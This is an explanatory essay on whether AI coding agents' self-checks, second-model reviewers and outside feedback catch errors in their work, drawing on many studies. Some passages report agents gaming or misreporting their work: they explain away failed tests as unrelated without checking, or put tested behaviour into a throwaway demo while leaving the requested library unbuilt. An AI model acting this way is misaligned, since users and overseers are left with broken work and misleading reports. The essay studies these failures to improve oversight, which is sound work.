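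Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty verifiers from 12 tasks. In 8 of them, the agent had tested only solutions that the verifier's mistaken condition allowed. In the other 8, the agent submitted the verifier without ever getting it to accept a complete solution. For one of these, in a banking task, the agent had listed the operations a solution could use but forgotten a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes, so the verifier rejected all nine valid solutions. The researchers chose these 16 to explain failures they had already seen, so the even split doesn't show how common each problem is.

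One suggested check is to change something that the task permits and see whether the verifier still accepts the solution. An agent could do this without outside help if it had carelessly added an extra condition to the verifier, but it would be less likely to try if it sincerely believed that the task ruled out the change.

### How much a passing test adds

Two studies measured how often an agent's work is correct after it passes the agent's own checks. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents build 73 software features, each in 2 to 10 stages. At every stage, the agent received a written specification and extended its own earlier code. Hidden tests then checked the new behaviour, but the agent never saw the results.

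The agent's own tests passed almost as often on work that failed the hidden tests as on work that passed them. Its last test run passed in 73.8% of stages. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages and 45.2% of the stages where the last run failed. These figures imply that the last run passed in about 77% of the stages that passed the hidden tests and about 70% of those that didn't.

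Passing the agent's own tests meant even less when the previous stage had failed. Only 24.5% of those stages passed the hidden tests, because the new code often depended on broken code. The agent's tests rarely covered earlier stages, and in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

The agents also tended to explain away bad results. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failed test, the agent claimed that the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it. It could have checked this by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage, but did so in only 23 of the 321.

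When the agent's tests addressed every acceptance criterion in the specification, 54.9% of stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 42.1% when they addressed only some. Writing more tests may not help by itself. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites an experiment in which telling agents to write more or fewer tests made no significant difference to their success. Many of the agents' tests served more to observe what the code did than to check it against a required answer.

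### Replaying an agent's first complete attempt

The FeatureArc figures describe work that the agents could already have corrected, so the figures don't show how much checking improved it. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of checking in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* by going back to each agent's first complete attempt.

The researchers recorded ten agents, each built on a different model, working on 89 tasks through a computer's command line. Three language models read each recording, marked the moment when the agent first had a complete solution, and noted whether its next round of checks revealed an error. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that moment in a fresh environment, ran the official tests, and compared those results with what the agent's own checks had found.

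Agents checked their first complete solution 99.53% of the time, although their basic instructions did not explicitly tell them to. They detected 61.43% of the wrong solutions. Solutions that failed a check were wrong 92.65% of the time, but only 51.52% of those that passed were correct.

Suppose an agent with these average rates makes 100 first attempts, 32 of them correct. It will find errors in about 42 of the 68 wrong attempts, and the other 26 will pass. About 29 of the 32 correct attempts will also pass. So 55 attempts pass, but only about 52% of them are correct. That is still a far larger increase from the initial 32% than the increase in FeatureArc.

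The two studies used different tasks and agents, but the timing of the measurements probably explains part of the difference. Luo and colleagues looked at the first round of checks, when many easily detected errors were still present. By the end of a stage in FeatureArc, the agent had usually fixed the errors its tests could detect, so most of the remaining errors were in code that passed those tests.

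Checking and repair raised the average share of correct solutions from 31.93% on first attempts to 57.34% on final ones. Every agent improved, by between 14.6 and 36.5 percentage points. The agents repaired only about half of the errors that their first checks detected, so better repairs could raise the gain further.

In one task, an agent had to complete a formal proof that n + m = m + n. Its first proof contained a faulty step, which it found by running a proof checker, a program that checks each step. It corrected the error and passed the official test. The agent had made a mistake in carrying out the task, and it had little room to misunderstand what to prove because the user's file already stated the theorem. The proof checker also applied a standard that came from outside the agent. Other agents got similar help from compilers and databases, so the 25.4 points don't measure what an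 agent could gain by relying only on its own judgement.

Stronger agents tended to detect a smaller share of their errors, as these three examples show.

| Agent's model | First attempts correct | Wrong attempts detected | Passed attempts correct | Final solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | 26.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 78.7% |

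This fits the earlier finding in *Variation in Verification* that stronger models make errors that are harder to spot. A pass from GPT-5.5 is still more trustworthy than one from the small Qwen model, mainly because GPT-5.5 was right more often to begin with.

Luo and colleagues also showed that agents can learn to check better. They had a stronger model take over from a smaller one after its first complete attempt, check the work and repair it. Training three smaller models on such examples raised their success rates by 10 to 17 points. They kept only the examples that passed the official tests, so the training used information that the smaller models could not have supplied themselves.

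The study depends on three language models to interpret the recordings. Their labels were 77–87% accurate on 20 recordings that people had reviewed. The researchers combined the three sets of labels, which should remove some mistakes. They did not sort the missed errors by cause.

### Misreadings, weak tests and missing requirements

An agent's tests can miss an error for at least three reasons, and better tests by the same agent would address only one of them reliably.

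| Cause | Example | Kind of error | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misread a stated requirement | It takes "list price" to mean the price of one item, when the request means the total | Representation error | An expected answer from someone who read the request correctly |
| The agent understood the requirement but tested it poorly | It knows that quantity matters, uses the wrong column by accident, and tests only customers who buy the same quantity each year | Execution slip | Better tests, which the agent could write itself |
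| The request left the requirement out | The administrator never mentions legal holds | Representation error | The user, or a document such as the register of holds |

The error in the fourth TPC-DS query could belong in either of the first two rows, because the program and its tests would look the same whether the model misunderstood the price or chose the wrong column by mistake.

The data from Liu and colleagues suggest that weak tests are a large part of the problem. Of the 24 broken requirements that no test covered, 17 appeared in the model's plan, so the model had apparently noticed them but failed to implement or test them properly. These failures look more like slips than misreadings, although a model can mention a requirement in its plan and still misunderstand it.

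Wang and colleagues studied 239 stages in which the agent's tests passed and addressed every criterion but the code failed the hidden tests. They excluded stages that followed a failure, so broken code from the previous stage didn't cause these failures. In 54.4% of cases, the cause was faulty logic or a misread specification, and in 24.3% the agent had missed a case or implemented only part of the feature. The larger category doesn't separate faulty logic from misread specifications, so the share of misreadings remains unknown.

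They also checked whether the agents could have known what the hidden tests required. In a sample of 60 such stages, they looked at the first requirement that the code failed to meet. The specifications stated it explicitly in 34 cases and implied it in 12. In the other 14, it followed from the code the agent started with. None of the 60 requirements depended on information the agent lacked, unlike the column names in the data tasks.

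Researchers could learn more by asking the agent, in a fresh conversation, what the specification requires in the case it got wrong. A correct answer would suggest that the agent had made a slip, and the same wrong answer would suggest that it had misread the specification. If nobody wrote the requirement down, neither answer would establish the cause of the error.

### Hidden tests are also a stand-in for intent

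These studies all treat hidden tests or reference outputs as the correct standard. These come from outside the agent, so they can expose mistakes that the agent repeats in its own tests. But they are still someone's representation of what the software should do, and they can be wrong.

Some hidden tests accept bad work. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) used a coding agent to audit 20,375 submitted solutions to programming problems and found 589 faulty ones that the official tests had accepted. Yin and colleagues removed 45 of their original 267 tasks because of faults in the source benchmarks. In 35 of these, the official checker counted skipped tests as passes.

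Hidden tests can also reject good work. *Beyond Code Generation* warns that overly narrow tests may fail a sound solution. Wang and colleagues excluded five tasks whose tests required behaviour that the specifications didn't mention. Liu and colleagues couldn't reproduce two data tasks. In one, the stored reference had 53 rows, but the query returned 2,513 when they ran it again, so no correct program could have matched both.

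Agents may also pass the tests without producing what the user requested. In *Building to the Test* (2026), researchers asked agents to write a software library for other programs to use. When the agents could run the tests while they worked, they put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration and left the library unused or missing. Their high scores were therefore weak evidence that the user had a working library.

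Real developers had already built each feature in FeatureArc, and a language model wrote the specifications from their code and the hidden tests, so some agreement between the specifications and the tests is built in. The researchers reviewed the tasks by hand, but the 52.7% figure still measures how often agents reproduced the behaviour those developers chose. Other users might have wanted the features to behave differently.

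*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), a study of how models write tests, concludes that writing a correct specification still requires a human. Even a specification written by a person will cover only what that person thought to include.

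## A second model as the reviewer

A coding agent that misreads a request often writes tests that repeat the mistake. A natural remedy is to have a reviewer, either a fresh copy of the model or a different model, judge the work against principles that people wrote. The reviewer will usually catch some errors that the agent missed. How many it catches depends on how good it is and on whether the two tend to miss the same things.

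### Fresh reviewers for an agent's plans

Seth Herd (2023), in *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*, proposed building such a review into language model agents. Before the agent acts on a plan, its software would start a fresh instance of the model, which has not seen the agent's earlier reasoning, and ask it to criticise the plan. The prompts would cover how likely the plan is to achieve the stated goals, how it could fail, and what its worst side effect might be. Further instances could estimate the probability of each side effect, and the software would average their estimates. If a side effect was serious and likely enough, the agent would have to revise the plan or ask a person.

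Herd compares this to having a newcomer review each plan that a committee produces. The committee can influence the newcomer only through the way it describes the plan. Using several different models would also make it harder for the reviewers to collude. He expects developers to accept the extra cost because a reviewer that looks for harmful plans can also look for ineffective ones.

A reviewer's findings depend largely on its prompt. Suppose the prompt includes the administrator's request to delete old backups and asks whether the agent's list contains only files older than 90 days. The reviewer will repeat the agent's check and pass the 20 files on legal hold. If the prompt instead asks how deleting these files could harm the company, the reviewer may well mention lawsuits. It has no more information than the agent had, but the role of looking for harm can lead it to use knowledge that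 the agent didn't apply.

Herd acknowledges that internal review might make agents pursue their goals reliably, but that they might still interpret those goals differently than their creators intended. He therefore thinks review from outside the agent, and the agent's willingness to accept correction, will remain critical.

### Judging against written principles

In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model already checks draft answers against a list of written principles during training, criticising and rewriting those that break them. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Herd's proposal would instead use the criticism to stop or change a particular plan.

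OpenAI announced a related method, *deliberative alignment*, in December 2024. A model is first given the relevant part of a written specification and writes answers whose reasoning refers to the rules. The developers delete the specification from these examples and train the model on the rest, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. In a second stage, another model, given the specification, scores new answers, and the developers use the scores to train the first model further. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user disguised a forbidden request with a cipher, and the trained model identified the request as forbidden while working through it.

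Models can judge work against clear written criteria about as well as people can. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,458 cases, each pairing one criterion with a research report or the record of a coding agent's work. They scored 18 models on recognising both satisfied and unsatisfied criteria, so that guessing would score 50%. The best model scored 94.7% on the reports, where human annotators averaged 94.5%. Another model scored 89.4% on the coding records, where human annotators averaged 90.5%. But the researchers had removed the roughly 6% of criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, which are the ones readers would be most likely to interpret differently from the person who wrote them.

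A judge can misapply even a fairly clear criterion. In an example that Peng and colleagues condensed from a real case, the criterion was whether an assistant had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. A user asked for a secret key, and the assistant rightly refused but explained that the workspace had a strict rule against exposing secrets. The judge passed the reply because the assistant had kept the key secret. The human verdict was a fail because the assistant had revealed the rule.

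Adding a second judge would not help if it read the criterion in the same way. Suppose the administrator's company gives both the agent and its reviewer a written principle, "Never delete records that the company must keep." Both take "must keep" to mean the company's ordinary retention period of 90 days. The agent lists all 300 old backups for deletion, and the reviewer quotes the principle and approves the list. The text came from outside both models, but each model applies its own reading of it. If M₁ is the agent's reading and M₂ is the reviewer's, the reviewer's verdict on an output *y* is

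V₂ = v(y, M₂, r)

where *r* stands for chance, as before. If M₂ is the same as M₁, this is the agent's self-check with a different reviewer's name on it. Training has the same weakness. If the model that scores the answers shares a misreading of the specification with the model that learns from them, it will reward that misreading. If M₂ differs from M₁, the reviewer may object, and the software will know that at least one of the two readings is wrong.

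### How often two reviewers miss the same error

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 40% of errors, and an error gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are unrelated, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of errors get through. More generally, if *m* is the miss rate of each reviewer and ρ is the correlation between their misses,

P(both miss) = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

The correlation is 0 if one reviewer's misses say nothing about the other's, and 1 if both miss exactly the same errors.

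| Correlation | Errors that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 30% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% |

Two reviewers whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 can still share a group of errors that neither ever catches. Suppose that 75 of 100 errors are execution slips and 25 are representation errors. Each reviewer independently misses 20% of the slips, or 15. Both read the request as the agent did, so both miss all 25 representation errors. Each reviewer therefore misses 40 errors in total. Only 3 slips get past both reviewers, but so do all 25 representation errors, which gives the 28 shared misses in the middle row of the table.

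A third reviewer of the same kind would lower the total to 25.6, and adding more could never bring it below 25. If the reviewers' misses were unrelated, a third would lower the total to 6.4.

The correlation alone therefore can't show whether reviewers share a misreading or just find some errors harder than others. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined automatic checkers that score several answers to the same question during training. It found that the checkers' errors within each group of answers were substantially dependent, but it could not separate faults in the checkers from differences in how hard the questions were.

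Adding a second reviewer also increases false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of good outputs and their errors are independent, 19% of good outputs will draw at least one objection.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers had to consider shared errors long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, a method from the 1970s, several teams separately write versions of a program from the same specification. A voting system then runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

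In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and the researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

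Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 tests, according to a reanalysis in the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and the shared faults that the researchers examined first all involved students from both universities. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0° or 180°, but more than one student checked for only one of these. Knight and Leveson blamed such faults on gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and computer arithmetic, not on the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment. Some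 supporters of N-version programming disputed the findings. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing the work inaccurately.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Using a different agent system often did not change which inputs a program failed on. There were 158 pairs of programs from different systems in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

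The most common mistake was again geometrical. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which can be much smaller if the points lie nearly in a line. Ron and colleagues traced faults in only two of the 15 launch conditions to an ambiguity in the specification. The specification allowed two ways of measuring an angle, and rounding made their results differ in very close cases.

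Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. More than half of the single programs' failures came from one very bad program, which the other two members of any group could outvote. But the groups that failed averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than the average single program. Presumably two or more programs in each of these groups contained the same mistake about the circle and outvoted any correct one.

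### Errors that language models share

*Verification Mirage*, a study of medical images, found that a model accepted 71.0% of its own wrong answers on average. All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with adjusted odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At these ratios, a model that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of comparable errors of its own.

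Reluctance to contradict the answers they were shown does not fully explain why the models accepted them. When the models in *Verification Mirage* answered the questions again without seeing the original wrong answer, their new answer repeated the mistake, or was compatible with it, 79.0% of the time. Repeated review didn't help much. After five rounds in which a model revised its answers using its own verdicts, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and approved by the model. The model had corrected no more than 5.9% in any dataset.

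Using a different model as the reviewer should help, but different models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second comparison, of 349 models on a leaderboard whose questions usually had more options, the rates were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement is probably because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

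Suppose a second model reviews each answer by working out its own and accepts the first model's answer if the two match. Suppose it is also wrong on half of the questions the first model gets wrong. If the two models give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, the second model will accept 30% of the first model's errors. If it instead chose at random among three wrong options whenever it was wrong, it would accept about 17%.

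Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and Writer, had no publicly known connection but gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Using one model's answers as the key for marking others overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because errors they shared with that model counted as correct.

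*HALLMARK* (2026), a study of how well models detect fabricated references, found that models similarly prone to false alarms also made similar errors, so combining their verdicts added little independent evidence. Two of the models missed the same 30 fabricated references, and the study suggests that detecting these may require a database lookup.

These experiments measured errors of fact or of programming, for which the researchers had correct answers. It seems reasonable to infer that two models would also misread a person's intent in the same way, because models trained on similar text will probably settle on the same reading of a vague sentence. If the user left an exception out of the request, both models have to guess at it. Shared habits of reading also prevent many mistakes, since the usual reading of a sentence is normally the right one. But when a user wants something unusual,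 two models could easily agree on the ordinary interpretation, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they had understood her.

### What a different reviewer can add

The case for using a different model has good support. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They measured the improvement from keeping only the answers that a reviewer accepts:

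gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Then 73% of the accepted answers are correct. If the reviewer accepts only 25% of the wrong answers, that share rises to 84%.

Gains were largest when the reviewer came from a different family of models, and smallest when a model reviewed its own answers. A model also gained less from a reviewer whose answers were similar to its own. Stronger models tended to be worse at reviewing their own answers and better at reviewing those of other families. One possible reason is that many recent models already check their work while they answer, so a further check adds little. Qwen3 models, for example, checked their work in 96% of their outputs.

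This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models share more of their errors. A strong reviewer gets fewer questions wrong, so it can catch many of a weaker model's mistakes even if the weaker model also makes the few mistakes that the reviewer does.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, counted how many errors a pair of reviewers found. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, then planted 150 errors in them. In the main comparison, a fresh session of Claude found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64.

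| Pair of reviews | Planted errors found by at least one |
|---|---|
| Two by Claude, in separate sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

Claude and GPT-5.4 missed the same 65 errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses had been unrelated. The correlation between their misses was about 0.31, so the second model's misses were partly, but far from fully, independent of the first's.

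The gain may not come only from the difference between the models. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. Song matched findings to errors automatically, partly by comparing the wording of the findings with Korean descriptions of the errors. Most of Claude's reviews in the main comparison were in English, so the matching may have missed some of the errors Claude found. The study is a single-author preprint, and its records of Claude's reviews contain only findings that a Claude session copied into files, so nobody can check them against Claude's raw output.

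The reviewers in this comparison saw the finished work but not the original request. They could find factual errors and contradictions, but they could not tell whether the work was what someone had asked for. A misunderstood request often shows up in the finished work as a missing function. In a separate condition, GPT-5.4 also saw the request, but even with the request it found only 21% of the missing functions, compared with 58% of the factual errors.

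Different roles can help even when the same model plays all of them. *Verification Mirage* proposes MirageCheck, a method for rechecking answers that the model has already accepted. A fresh copy of the model produces a rival answer without seeing the original, and the method turns the difference between them into a narrow question about the image. Another copy answers that question without seeing either answer. The software keeps the original only if that reply supports it. MirageCheck accepted wrong answers at a rate 14.6 percentage points lower than the best alternative that also judged without relying on the original answer.

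This works because the image contains evidence that can settle the question. A reviewer checking whether a request was misread needs comparable evidence. One reader of Herd's essay suggested having reviewers study whole textbooks on the subject of a plan. That could fill gaps in their general knowledge, but they would not learn which of a particular company's files are on legal hold.

Giving one reviewer the right information can help more than adding many reviewers who lack it. In the earlier example with 100 errors, two reviewers who read the request as the agent did together missed 28, and adding more reviewers like them could not bring the total below 25. Suppose the second reviewer can also consult the register of legal holds and other company records, and these expose 15 of the 25 representation errors. The two reviewers then miss 3 slips and 10 representation errors, or 13 in all,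 which is fewer than the 16 they would have missed if each still missed 40 errors and their misses were independent.

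## Verdicts and answers from outside the system

The register of legal holds helps a reviewer because it contains information nobody gave the agent. Many outside signals give less information. Suppose the administrator looks for an old backup, finds it gone and tells the agent only that the result is wrong. She hasn't mentioned legal holds, but her verdict, unlike that of a self-check, depends on what she wants.

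In the earlier notation, her verdict is V = v(y, I), so hearing it can change the probability of a given intent. Suppose the agent starts out 90% sure that the age rule covers everything she wants, and gives a 10% chance to some unstated exception. If there is an exception, she will reject the list. If there isn't, she will reject it only when a slip has survived the agent's checks, which happens 5% of the time. After a rejection, the probability of an exception is

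0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 69%

A failed check against the age rule would have left it at 10%. The agent still doesn't know what the exception is. If it can think of ten equally likely exceptions, each now has a probability of about 7%. She would help much more by naming one file that should have stayed.

### Twenty requests in a row

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* measures how much verdicts like hers help coding agents. Two researchers at Amazon built 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request is for the behaviour that the project's developers added at that point. A language model wrote the request from the developers' tests, which the agent never sees. Models from three families had to agree that each request contained enough information for an agent to pass its tests, and the developers' own code had to pass every test at every stage.

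The agent receives each request in a fresh conversation and works on the code it left last time. Hidden tests then check the new behaviour and everything built earlier, but nobody tells the agent the result. A chain counts as complete if the code passes all the tests after the twentieth request.

The researchers tested ten agents, each using a different model, and gave them eight attempts at every chain. On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 67%, and Claude Opus 4.8 worst, at 39%.

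Much of this drop comes from a small chance of error repeated on every request. In chains with no mistakes so far, the agents made one on roughly 3–6% of requests. At a rate of 4.5%, the chance of getting through all 20 requests without a mistake is 0.955²⁰, or about 40%, which is close to the 39% of chains in which the agents missed no request and broke nothing along the way. In the other completed chains, the agents made mistakes but happened to repair them before the end.

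Mistakes also made further mistakes more likely. After submitting faulty work without knowing it, GPT-6 Astra failed the next request 28.5% of the time. It failed the same requests 13.5% of the time when the researchers had it start from the developers' correct code. For Kimi K3, the two figures were 25.0% and 5.6%. The difference for Claude Fable 5 was smaller and could have been due to chance. When the agents' own earlier code had been verified as correct, they did nearly as well as they did on the developers' code, with a gap of less than 4 percentage points for every model.

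One chain shows how an agent can lose information the user has already supplied. The eighth request asked for three *decorators*, labels that a Python programmer attaches to a function, and said that two of them should also register a command when used alone. GPT-5.6 built this correctly. The ninth request asked for all three to work together. The agent, now in a new conversation, saw that the decorators were recent, concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve", and removed the behaviour the eighth request had asked for. Its own checks and the hidden test for the ninth request passed, but two tests for the eighth failed.

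In 38.5% of the first failures, everything in the new request worked and only older behaviour broke. A user who tested only what she had asked for would have approved all of these.

### Agents as judges of finished work

The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Submissions whose last tests had passed still failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, almost as often as submissions overall (8.6%). Writing good tests was also difficult. A correct human program passed only 30–56% of the test suites that four of the models wrote. The same suites rejected between 13% and 84% of wrong programs, depending on the model, though these figures come from only 7 to 20 projects per model. Claude Fable 5's suites accepted the correct program most often but also caught the fewest wrong ones.

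The researchers also asked each of the ten models to review finished programs. The set paired each wrong program with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewers could write and run tests. On average, they were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some accepted nearly everything, while others rejected about half of the correct programs.

| Reviewer | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Pairs with both judged correctly |
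|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

The reviewers did much worse than the terminal agents that detected 61% of their wrong first attempts, but the reviewers' task was harder. Every wrong program they saw had already passed its author's own checks, so most of the easy errors were gone. Each GPT model also accepted far more of its own wrong programs (68–82%) than of those from other models (37–52%).

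### One message and one repair

The researchers reran the chains with one change to see what a verdict from outside would add. After each failed request except the last, they gave the agent the request again in a fresh conversation and told it that verification had failed, but not what was wrong. The agent had one chance to repair the code before the next request.

With this message, the agents completed 59% of chains instead of 51%. GLM-5.3 gained 22 percentage points and GPT-5.6 gained 1. For three of the ten models, the gain was small enough that it could be due to chance. The repairs also raised the share of chains in which an agent broke something that worked, by 3 to 9 points.

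A successful repair also made failure on later requests less likely. In an earlier run of the experiment, GPT-6 Astra failed the next request 5.1% of the time after a successful repair and 28.2% of the time after an unsuccessful one. Some of that gap may exist because mistakes that are easy to repair also do less damage.

The agents might have improved just because they started afresh. To test this, the researchers restarted three models on their broken code without any message, and the models failed the next request about as often as before, or slightly more often. But the models went straight on to the next request, so this control doesn't show how much the agents would have gained from a second try at the old request without a verdict.

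More specific verdicts helped more. The researchers tried three kinds of feedback with two of the models, this time continuing the conversation in which the agent had made the mistake.

| What the agent was told | Mistakes GPT-5.6 repaired | Mistakes Kimi K3 repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Verification failed, once | 30.0% | 29.5% |
| Verification failed, up to eight times | 53.9% | 58.7% |
| Verification failed, once, with the names of the failing tests | 46.4% | 46.8% |

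Naming the tests one time helped about as much as three or four bare rejections. This makes sense if the agent can infer from a rejection that its reading is probably wrong but still has to guess the right one. Even after eight rejections, more than 40% of the mistakes remained.

A real user will sometimes reject correct work. In a further experiment, the researchers rejected correct submissions at random. GPT-5.6 resubmitted the same code after only 1.4% of these mistaken rejections, but its changes did no harm 97% of the time. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the share of completed chains by at most 2 percentage points. Rejecting half of the correct submissions removed most of the benefit of rejecting incorrect ones.

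### Asking the user

The verdicts in these experiments came from tests that already existed. For a new request, somebody has to supply the verdict, and users may not want to read code or write tests. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system that lets users judge examples instead. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests. The user accepts or rejects a test, and the system discards the programs that are inconsistent with that answer.

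In a study with 15 programmers, those using TiCoder were significantly more likely to judge correctly whether AI-written code was right, and they reported less mental effort. The researchers also tested the method with four models on two sets of Python problems, with an idealised simulated user answering in place of a person. Within five answers, the share of problems that the system's first suggestion solved rose by about 46 percentage points on average. Real users who misread a test or aren't sure what they want would probably gain less.

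An agent can also ask the user questions in ordinary language. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave coding agents vague versions of bug reports and a simulated user who had the full report. Agents did significantly better when they asked questions, but the models had trouble telling which reports were missing something, and an agent has no reason to ask about a gap it hasn't noticed.

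### Which question to ask

Even an agent that is willing to ask has to choose a question, and it normally chooses with the same representation that the question is supposed to test. Suppose an agent writes ten candidate scripts for deleting old backups. Six count a file's age from when someone last changed it, and four from when someone created it. The agent looks for a test on which the scripts disagree. A file that is 100 days old but changed yesterday splits them six to four, so the user's answer is worth

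−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.97 bits

All ten scripts delete a test file that is under legal hold, so the agent expects to learn nothing from her answer and never shows her that test. Her answer about dates would settle a real doubt, but the 20 held files would still be deleted. The travel assistant in the off-switch calculation made the same mistake when it bought the ticket without asking, because its own estimate gave it no reason to ask.

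An open question avoids some of this. If the agent asks whether any old backups should stay, she has to think of legal holds, but the agent doesn't. The agent could also show her files picked at random from the list. If 20 of 300 files are held, a sample of 10 has about a 50% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 30 about 89%. Random choice works because it doesn't depend on what the agent believes. However, it is slow when exceptions are rare, and she has to recognise a held file.

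Asking can fail even in a careful process. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, agents rebuilt ten Linux utilities with the published manual as the only specification. The main agent turned the manual into a checklist of features and a set of tests. It then listed every point where it found the manual incomplete or ambiguous, suggested an answer to each, and left the decision to a human operator. A second agent criticised the design until it had no more objections.

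This process produced the incomplete version of *make*. The operator could settle only the questions that reached them. Real software exposed the gaps because its developers had written their build files for the existing *make*, using features that the agents had left out. A failed build also shows where the problem is, so it is more like a named test failing than a rejection with no explanation.

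The researchers also fed the utilities large amounts of random input and counted crashes and hangs. By this measure, the agents' programs were typically as reliable as the standard human-written versions, and often more so. They had fewer memory errors but hung more often. Random input is also an outside check, but it tests only for failures that nobody wants in any program, so a version of *make* that lacks half its features can still do well on it.

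### Looking it up or asking the developers

An agent shouldn't ask about something it could look up. The administrator would be right to be annoyed by a question about legal holds if the register were in the same folder as the backups. It would be useful to know how much of what agents miss is already in their workspace, and how much only the people behind the project know.

In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 5,086 requirements from eight software projects, together with the developers' own tests. Each requirement describes a situation, an action and the result that should follow. For example, if a backup is more than 90 days old and the clean-up runs, the backup should be gone. An LLM agent has to turn each requirement into a working test without seeing the code that produces the behaviour.

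A test that passes on the correct program may still check almost nothing. The researchers therefore made many small changes to the program, each introducing a fault, and noted which faults the developers' test detected. They called a generated test *behaviourally adequate* only if it passed on the correct program and caught every fault the developers' test had detected.

The researchers ran the agents on 2,051 of the requirements under two conditions. In one, they hid only the code for the behaviour in question. In the other, they hid all of the program's working code and left only its declarations, such as the names of functions and their inputs.

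| Agent and model | Passing tests, other code visible | Passing tests, all code hidden | Adequate tests, other code visible | Adequate tests, all code hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.8% | 75.4% | 33.8% | 33.7% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80.9% | 78.4% | 35.9% | 34.8% |
| Codex with GPT-6 Sol | 73.5% | 65.3% | 31.3% | 29.1% |

Across all eight combinations of agent, model and settings, hiding the rest of the code lowered the share of tests that passed by up to 10 percentage points, but lowered the share of adequate tests by less than 4. Seeing the other code seems to have helped agents write tests that ran, but it seems to have helped them little in working out what the developers wanted to check. According to Qi and colleagues, 90–99% of the tests that passed but missed faults fell short where the requirement was ambiguous about the starting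 situation or didn't state the expected result.

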